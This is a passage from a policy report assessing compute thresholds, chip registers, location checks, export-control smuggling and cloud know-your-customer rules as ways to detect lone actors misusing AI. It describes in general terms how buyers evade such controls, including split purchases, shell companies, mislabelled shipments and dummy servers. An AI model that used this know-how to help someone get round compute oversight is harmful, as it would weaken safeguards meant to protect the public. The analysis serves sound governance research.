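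Fine-tuning raises a legal question because a small job can push a large model's total compute over a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the US order did not address this. The EU Act counts all compute used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning. On a literal reading, someone who spent $5 adapting a model already above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have produced a new model with systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines avoid this result by treating a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that would be 1.4×10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 14 years on the eight-chip machine.

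*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing reporting threshold leaves out inference, the computing needed to get answers from a finished model. A small actor who only runs a downloaded model could therefore keep a rented machine busy for years without getting any closer to one.

### Proposals for much lower thresholds

Some researchers want far lower thresholds, mainly to stop anyone from building AI that humans cannot control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Each of those four would ban training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations across the proposals. Three of them would also require licences or monitoring for smaller runs, starting at a threshold between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The same three would apply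 such rules to computing clusters, starting at 16 H100 chips in the strictest proposal and about 1,000 in the loosest.

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Every 90 days, governments would send an international body an updated register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. Governments would also need approval before moving any of the chips.

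Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that number fits their limits on training. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need prior approval, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. They calculate that 16 H100s, using fast 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. At the slower rate in the table above, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the lower limit, and eight would need 36. A small group that rented eight H100s for a month would stay just under even the lower limit, and the $5 fine-tuning job would fall below it by a factor of about 6,000.

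The hardware limit is lower than it sounds because chips have improved. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Counts of existing chips allow a rough estimate of how many innocent owners would have to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and most modest clusters outside China must be in this group. If each of these chips counts as one H100 and each owner has 17, just over the limit, there are about 200,000 owners. An average of 100 chips gives 34,000 owners, and an average of 1,000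 gives 3,400.

The middle figure is the most plausible, but it is a guess. An older estimate put the number of data centres that could power at least 100 H100s at 10,000 to 30,000, but many of those contain no AI chips. If 30,000 owners had to register and ten of them were planning an attack, which is surely an overestimate, only one registered owner in 3,000 would be worth investigating. The register would be unlikely to include a lone actor, because Scher and colleagues set the limit high enough to spare hobbyists. It would also miss a group that rented a server, because it lists machines and their locations, not the customers who use them.

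Officials would also struggle to find owners who did not register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, which have large, distinctive cooling equipment. But a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings have similar power use. Scher and colleagues allow two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, mainly through sting operations, compensation for owners who hand over their chips, and monitoring of the black market. They do not plan to register single H100s, but they want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above the capacity of one H100, which is the part of their plan that comes closest to covering individual buyers.

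A gaming card would still be exempt, since MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. To cover the machines on which a lone actor could run a good open-weight model, the threshold would have to fall to a fraction of one H100. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, so the register would then consist mostly of people who play video games and businesses whose ordinary work, as Puri found, often needs more compute than a harmful campaign.

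In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards among the measures a government might need, possibly with compulsory monitoring of some hardware. They give this option their lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning that nobody has a working prototype or that important details are still undefined. They hope consumer computers can stay exempt unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. Both conditions already hold for several kinds of misuse open to small actors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a longer research agenda by Barnett and Scher (2025), leaves open which compute a government would have to monitor after a halt.

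Scher and colleagues go further and say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked. But they also expect better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. A limit of 16 H100s would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and to a fifth of a single H100 after four, which is within the range of a gaming PC. They would prevent this by banning much of the research that makes AI more efficient. Without that ban, the threshold would either go out of date or have to cover computers in people's homes.

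### Purchases divided into parts

Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers used to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime even when the money was legally obtained. Banks must also add together the cash transactions they know one customer has made in a day, and report patterns that look like deliberate splitting.

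A buyer could divide a purchase among suppliers, spread it over months or split it among the members of a group. Each supplier would then see only a small customer, because a cloud company cannot know what its customer rents from competitors. To see the total, an authority would need records from every supplier, all tied to the same verified identity. It would also have to collect details of customers below the threshold, since nobody can tell in advance which small purchases will add up to a large one. That would remove the main advantage of a threshold, which is that it leaves small customers alone.

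Even a complete set of records would not connect the members of a group. Four people who each rent a few chips under their own names look like unrelated customers until someone discovers that they are working together. Finding such connections is the job of group-based intelligence, so a threshold would be most useful against groups that investigators already know about. Joining records should work better against a lone actor, because there is only one identity to link the purchases to. But a lone actor has little reason to split purchases, because the whole plan may cost less than a single reportable order.

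Lawmakers can make it harder to evade a threshold by splitting a cluster. The US order counted only machines in a single data centre, so two half-sized clusters in different places would have escaped it. The MIRI draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work on the same job. It also limits their combined memory and bans owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still assemble a cluster from chips bought individually. They decided against registering every sale because they expect few such chips to remain once inspectors have dealt with the large clusters, and because they trust whistleblowers to reveal new clusters.

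The same problem arises if the machines stay apart and train a model together. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast links, so they sit in the same building. Researchers have found ways for scattered machines to work alone for longer and exchange much less data over the internet. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that contributors on several continents had trained on a trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6×10<sup>22</sup> operations. Covenant-72B, which another open project completed in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5×10<sup>23</sup> operations.

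Scattered training has therefore passed the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and the old US threshold for biological models, but it has reached only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to make any threshold harder to enforce. It worries people who want to stop states and companies from training large models in secret, and the MIRI draft would restrict research on it. Scattered training is much less attractive to a small group planning an attack. Both projects recruited contributors in public, and a conspiracy that did so would expose itself to informants and tip-offs. Its members could more easily download a finished model.

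### Is compute still a useful measure of danger?

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is more dangerous. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, disputed this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture. Better data, further training and more computing when the model is used can all improve a model without a larger initial training run. One of Hooker's examples was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from the year before.

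In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a crude measure but defended thresholds based on it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, an outsider can check it at least roughly, and it rises with cost, so small developers escape the burden. They proposed using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, then testing those models to judge how dangerous they are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes much the same view and warns that a more cautious threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> might burden developers unnecessarily.

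Neither side treats the compute threshold as a measure of danger, but they disagree about how much a first filter can acceptably miss. For large developers, Heim and Koessler have the better case, because a regulator needs some way to choose which models to test and nobody has found a simpler one. Their argument does not extend to lone actors, because models below the threshold are never examined more closely. The exemption for small developers, which Heim and Koessler count as an advantage, covers everyone that a search for lone actors is meant to find.

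Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's argument. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that a model answering in one pass needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to reach. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might match it by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, even that model falls below the thresholds in California and New York. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than half of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

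At the same time, more models are exceeding the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites an estimate that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. As training budgets grow, the Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep the list of models short, but it would have to lower it to keep covering the same capabilities as they come to require less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability really does fall threefold each year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 4×10<sup>23</sup> in 2026. Training it would still take nearly four years on eight H100s, but a university laboratory with a hundred could do it.

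## What sellers of AI chips can notice

Sellers can become suspicious of an order of any size, including one too small to meet any reporting threshold. How likely they are to do so depends mostly on the product. A company that orders servers full of data-centre chips deals with salespeople who need to know where the machines will go, while someone who buys a graphics card online may never deal with a person.

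### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

The size and speed of a chip's memory largely determine which models it can run. The memory has to hold the model, and its speed limits how fast the model can generate text, because the chip reads the whole of an ordinary model for each token. Dividing the memory speed by the size of the model's file therefore gives a rough upper limit in tokens per second. The table shows this limit for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose compressed file is 17 gigabytes, using Nvidia's published figures for the chips.

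| Hardware | Memory | Memory speed | TPP | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card, 2022) | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 5,285 | Qwen 3.8 27B at up to 59 tokens a second |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card, 2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 6,704 | Qwen 3.8 27B at up to 105 tokens a second |
| H100 (data-centre chip) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 15,824 | Qwen 3.8 27B at up to 197 tokens a second |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 26,800 GB/s | 126,592 | GLM-5.2, which needs about 380 GB |

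Even 59 tokens a second is about 44 words a second, far faster than anyone reads. An H100 therefore has little advantage over a gaming card for one person using one mid-sized model. It is better for training, for serving many users at once, and for linking with other chips to handle models too big for any single one. Cheaper gaming cards, with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, need smaller or more heavily compressed models. A laptop with 128 gigabytes can hold models that no gaming card can, but it runs them more slowly.

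The two markets differ more clearly in how products reach their buyers than in how fast the products are. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, exceeded the limit of 4,800 TPP that US export rules set in October 2023, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

### From the designer to the second-hand buyer

Nvidia designs the H100, a contract manufacturer makes it, and most customers receive it inside a server. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and others through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, which include TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, rarely sell to the companies that will use the chips. They supply resellers instead, which are mostly smaller firms around the world.

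Each company in the chain knows its own customer but may know very little about that customer's customers. Nvidia has contracts with its server builders and distributors. A server builder has the purchase order, the delivery address and the serial numbers of the machines. A distributor has similar details about its resellers, and often only the reseller deals with the final buyer.

Exporters normally have to file a shipment's details electronically before it leaves the United States. Customs officers, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can see these filings. BIS can also examine the exporter's invoices, licences and statements about how the customer will use the chips. But a sale from a reseller in Texas to a buyer in Ohio produces no export filing, so an investigator would have to get the details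 from the reseller, usually with a subpoena or a warrant.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, selling through a reseller also frees Nvidia and the server builders from liability for what happens to the chips afterwards, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Staying ignorant doesn't protect them, because exporters must ask questions when they see a suspicious sign. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, argue that companies still have reason to do only the minimum. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew.

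Nvidia sells the graphics chips for gaming cards to card makers such as Asus or MSI, which sell finished cards to distributors, shops and PC builders. An online shop keeps the buyer's name, address and payment details for deliveries and returns. A shop that takes cash may keep only a copy of the receipt. American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000 to the tax authority, but two or three cards would rarely cost that much. The police can obtain such records by legal order, but only if they already know which shop or person to ask about.

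Second-hand sales leave the fewest records. An online marketplace has accounts, messages and delivery addresses, but a cash sale between strangers who meet in person may leave only a few text messages. Since 2023, a US law has required online marketplaces to verify the identity of people who sell new goods in large volumes, but not the identity of buyers.

Data-centre chips are also sold second-hand. The ten old V100s that exceeded Puri's upper estimate for every simulated campaign cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. The detailed records from their first sale may lead only to a company that got rid of them years ago.

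### The warning signs in export guidance

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. Recent rules and guidance have added specific red flags for resellers and distributors, but enforcement still has gaps, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. The table lists some of the main red flags and what a shop would see if a private person bought a few gaming cards to use at home.

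| Warning sign | A private buyer of a few gaming cards |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not say what the product is for | Shops rarely ask, and "games" is a believable answer |
| The product does not fit the buyer's line of business | A private buyer has no line of business |
| The buyer has little or no business background | Applies to every private buyer |
| The buyer offers cash for something people usually finance | Many people pay for a card outright |
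| The buyer does not understand the product but still wants it | Common among people buying presents |
| The buyer declines installation or maintenance | Cards normally come with neither |
| The final delivery address is a freight company | Unusual, but suggests resale abroad |
| The equipment is unsuitable for its stated location | A card suits any home with a desktop computer |

Most of these signs depend on a mismatch between the buyer and the product. A salesperson would surely question a private person who ordered a new server with eight H100s for delivery to a house, because it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, draws up to 10 kilowatts and is far too loud for a home. But shops expect private buyers to order gaming cards. Quantity is then nearly the only sign left, and people also buy several cards at once to edit video, do research, mine cryptocurrency or build computers for sale.

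The guidance also covers exports, and a shop that sells a card to a local customer is not exporting it. Such a shop has no designated office to report suspicious sales to, unlike EU sellers of chemicals used in home-made bombs. Lawmakers could create one, but tens of millions of desktop graphics cards are shipped each year, so if shops reported just one sale in 1,000, they would file tens of thousands of reports. A shop assistant might notice a customer who talks about hurting people, but that could happen in any shop.

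### Registers of chips

A register of chips would record every owner, so it would not depend on sellers becoming suspicious. One worked-out design is OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, an international non-profit that would track chips that could contribute significantly to training a high-risk model.

The manufacturer would give each chip a software-readable identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and report that identifier to the register. Making forgery difficult should not cost much, since separate security chips that hold a secret key sell for under a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for an AI chip. The key would be safer inside the AI chip itself, however.

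When a chip was sold, the buyer, and preferably the seller too, would have to confirm the sale within about seven days. The register's operator would check an owner's identity once, when the owner opened an account, and companies would have to declare who really controls them. Cloud companies would record rentals in a similar way. Owners would also report any chip that broke or went missing. If many disappeared at once, investigators could look into whether the owner had secretly sold them.

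Owners might not bother to report any of this, so the design adds a deposit. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price to the register, which would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, or $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment could mean that a chip was not properly registered, so it would automatically alert the authorities, who would investigate the organisation last known to control the chip. Random checks would catch some false entries, and owners who made them would lose part of the deposit.

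OHGOOD leaves out most small buyers to spare them paperwork and protect their privacy. When a chip passes to a low-risk owner, the register would stop tracking it and keep only a detail such as the shop's order number. Auditors would check that large electronics shops' sales of this kind were genuine, and a high-risk organisation that later bought the chip would have to register it again. If the police found such a chip in a suspect's home, the order number could lead them to the original sale and help build a case, but it would not have alerted them to the suspect beforehand.

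The register might also drop older chips once they became obsolete for advanced work, which is roughly when individuals can afford them. OHGOOD's designer thinks catastrophic misuse by individuals is fairly plausible, particularly through fine-tuning, but concedes that compute governance probably doesn't address it well.

### Checking where a chip is

A register lists where chips ought to be. Location verification would test whether they are really there, and the leading method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip uses a secret key of its own to prove its identity in the reply, and the server measures the delay:

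greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They acknowledge that smugglers can manipulate the delays, and that a chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply. They also propose picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056, so removing a few more would cause little disruption.

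Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared timing checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. One of them reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little on its own, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection looks weaker now that Nvidia has tracking software in use. The second is sound and helps explain why the Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

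Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

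A lone actor could pass any of these checks, because the chip would be in the country where its owner legally bought it.

Checks on what a chip is doing would be more relevant, but proposals for them are less developed. The OHGOOD design suggests that chips might one day report how busy they are, and that developers might save copies of a model during training for inspectors to examine. A report of how busy a chip is could distinguish chips running at full capacity in a data centre from unused ones in a shop's stockroom, but it would not show whether a chip was fine-tuning a model or running a video game. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, which would have to verify the licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That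 could link every licensed chip to a named holder, though a person with no criminal record would presumably get a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks or similar measures for exported AI chips, was close to becoming law as of 5 December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster, a lawmaker, that the company could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

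Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The Act has little to do with private buyers in the version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It exempts chips inside the United States and chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Both exemptions apply to an American who buys a gaming card at home. For exported data-centre chips, the Commerce Department may keep a record of each chip's location and current user. A lone actor abroad who bought one could appear in that record, but only if the department chose to create it and the entry remained current after a private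 resale.

The amendment lets owners meet the requirement through inspections, sworn statements or timing checks, and it does not direct the department to require a kill switch. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original US Senate text. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are much too long and that the record of chips should be compulsory.

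### The evidence from chip smuggling

Export controls are the only large test of whether chip sellers notice customers they should refuse. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and Grunewald and Fist gathered the evidence on how well this worked. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and another a $103 million order.

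Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although the researchers warn that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Using a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

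Later evidence suggests that the trade continued. By Epoch AI's count, the chips alleged to have been diverted or gone missing were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

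Some of the deception was simple. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. Other schemes took more effort. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro prepared dummy servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines they had already smuggled to China.

A system that can miss 2,400 chips may well miss two. Some of the same companies sell both large and small orders, and a small order gives them less to notice and less reason to investigate.

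But these controls were meant to stop foreign companies, many of which bought through intermediaries outside American jurisdiction, and enforcement was thin. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. The smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double that annual budget. The results of such a poorly funded search for well-funded smugglers abroad are weak evidence of what a serious effort could find among ordinary customers at home. No one knows what share of smuggling the system missed, since the estimates are based on known cases.

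The failure of export controls therefore doesn't prove that sellers would overlook a lone actor. The way smuggling came to light is more discouraging, because smuggling involves many more people than a lone actor's purchase. Reporters found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, China, and several traders said that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. The trade needs advertisements, brokers, shippers and false documents, and anyone involved may talk. A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would reward those who do with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Buying a gaming card to use at home is legal, so a lone actor who does so needs no broker or false documents, and has no accomplice who might talk for a reward.

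## Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company deals with its customer for as long as the rental lasts, whereas a shop that sells a graphics card usually has no further contact with the buyer. The cloud company counts the hours used on each chip for billing, and it can end the rental at any time. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that this makes rented compute easier to control than exported chips, because a government has little say over what happens to a chip once it has left the country. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would build on this relationship by attaching a verified name to the account.

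### The steps of a check

Cloud companies would follow a procedure that banks have used for decades. Suppose two people who run a small company want to rent eight H100s for a month, for about $26,000.

The cloud company first asks a business customer for its legal name, registered address and tax number, and for the names, birth dates and home addresses of the people in charge. An individual would give only personal details. Under stricter rules, customers also have to explain what the computing is for.

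The cloud company then checks the answers against independent evidence, such as a company register or a government identity document. Online, customers often have to photograph a passport and then their face. The company must confirm that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person in front of the camera.

If the customer is a company, the provider must find out who really controls it. US Treasury rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Banks look for beneficial owners because criminals use shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, to hide their identities. This step doesn't help when a lone actor rents computing power in their own name.

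Once the provider has established the names, it rates the customer's risk by checking them against sanctions lists and considering where the customer is based and where the money comes from. It asks high-risk customers more questions. The provider keeps the file for several years in case investigators ask for it, reports customers who meet the authority's criteria, and refuses or closes accounts when the rules require it.

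Most of these steps establish who the customer is, and a lone actor with a clean record and a real passport would pass them all. Only the question about purpose deals with intentions, and the customer can lie. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot for a small business is a believable reason to rent eight H100s, and many honest customers would give it. Providers also can't check names against a list of people under confidential police investigation, because police forces don't share such lists with thousands of private companies.

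A verified name is more useful once the police have traced an attack to a rented server, because a throwaway email address might not identify the customer. The check may also deter someone who is nervous about leaving a name, but that person could run a smaller model on a home computer.

### A check for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the most detailed early plan for applying know-your-customer (KYC) rules to AI. It proposed that the US government require checks on customers who use enough compute to train one of the most advanced models. It suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time, and their developers could easily have afforded to comply.

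Providers would do most of the daily work. They would identify each customer and its owners, ask for a general description of the project, keep records and watch for one customer posing as several. They would also convert each customer's chip-hours into operations, which they can do without seeing the customer's data.

Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the check. If the threshold were GPT-4's 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> operations, a customer who ran eight H100s continuously at 40% utilisation would trigger the first warning after about a century.

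A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold, revise it as training became more efficient, and define the kinds of customer that providers must report. The department would also enforce the scheme with penalties and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. The suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than the leading models need. A citizen who uses their wages to rent a small amount of compute would show none of these signs.

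Egan and Heim acknowledged that the scheme would miss some dangerous models. They noted that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, or helped with targeted hacking, without needing much compute. They accepted this gap because a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They proposed other safeguards for these risks, such as intelligence monitoring of people already of concern and cooperation between government and industry against hackers.

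Checking only customers above a computing threshold is reasonable for a scheme meant to track advanced AI development. But it leaves lone actors to the intelligence services, and purchase monitoring is being considered because those services have difficulty finding such people. To include small customers, Egan and Heim suggested combining the scheme with a presidential order that already called for identity checks on foreign customers of every size. All accounts would get a light check, and those above the threshold would get a thorough one. Egan and Heim did not work out what the light check would involve.

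Their later submission supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in President Biden's order of October 2023, and proposed a way to monitor activity below it. Every six months, cloud companies would tell the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to each region. A jump in small rentals from China, for instance, might mean that developers there were splitting up large projects. Regional totals could reveal a national trend, but they would contain no names, and one person's rental would be too small to notice.

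Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so the companies would need official guidance or a new law. The method could catch a developer who spreads one large project over several clouds, but it would not help detect a lone actor whose $5 job needs only one.

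### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government first sought identity checks on cloud customers to counter hacking. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the policy to the SolarWinds break-in of 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks. In January 2021, just before leaving office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The work stalled after objections from industry. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived it and added a requirement to report large training runs.

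The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for an attack and quickly moved to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities, so American investigators had no such records to demand.

Every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have needed a customer identification programme, a written procedure for verifying foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and internet addresses. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, they would also have had to examine a customer's foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% test as the Treasury. Providers would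 also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers in the same way.

A separate duty would have required a provider to report to the department whenever it knew that a foreign customer's order could let the customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. According to Allison and Triolo, the report would have given the expected compute, the start and finish dates, details of the model and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. If the department identified a threat, it could have ordered providers to restrict or close the accounts of a particular foreign person or of customers from a particular country.

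Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they had a good programme for preventing abuse of their services. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, preferred such programmes to KYC and thought they would be more effective. In the earlier consultation, some respondents had opposed exemptions because they would leave gaps for hackers to use.

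The 2021 consultation drew 21 responses and is a rare source on what cloud companies knew about their customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, respondents said that providers collected no standard set of data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a means of payment. Some doubted that checks would work at all, because malicious hackers know how to avoid them.

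The doubt is plausible for the professional hackers the rule was meant to stop, though it rests on the respondents' opinions rather than on measurements. It applies less well to a careless novice. The young man who had Claude edit his CV while breaking into 14 companies was using a hacked server, but without it he might well have signed up for a server under his own name.

Companies also disagreed about how far a provider should have to investigate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a reportable model. This may be the only practical method for a small provider. It would work with a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but not with someone planning an attack,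 who would lie.

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department had apparently not finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although the entry's summary is based on a copy of the document from March 2025. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. But Trump's own 2021 order depends on a national emergency that a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended for another year, so the department could still issue the part on identity checks.

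Even if finalized, the proposed rule would have done little about an American lone actor, because the duty to verify applied to foreign customers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal would have required providers to identify the beneficial owner of every account, with further duties for foreign accounts. On that reading, an American renting a chip would have had to tell the provider who they were, but the provider would not have had to complete the full verification required for foreign customers or report the American.

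Both presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power only over threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. Checks on Americans who rent computing power from American companies would probably need a new law from Congress, and lawmakers would have to defend those checks to millions of ordinary customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

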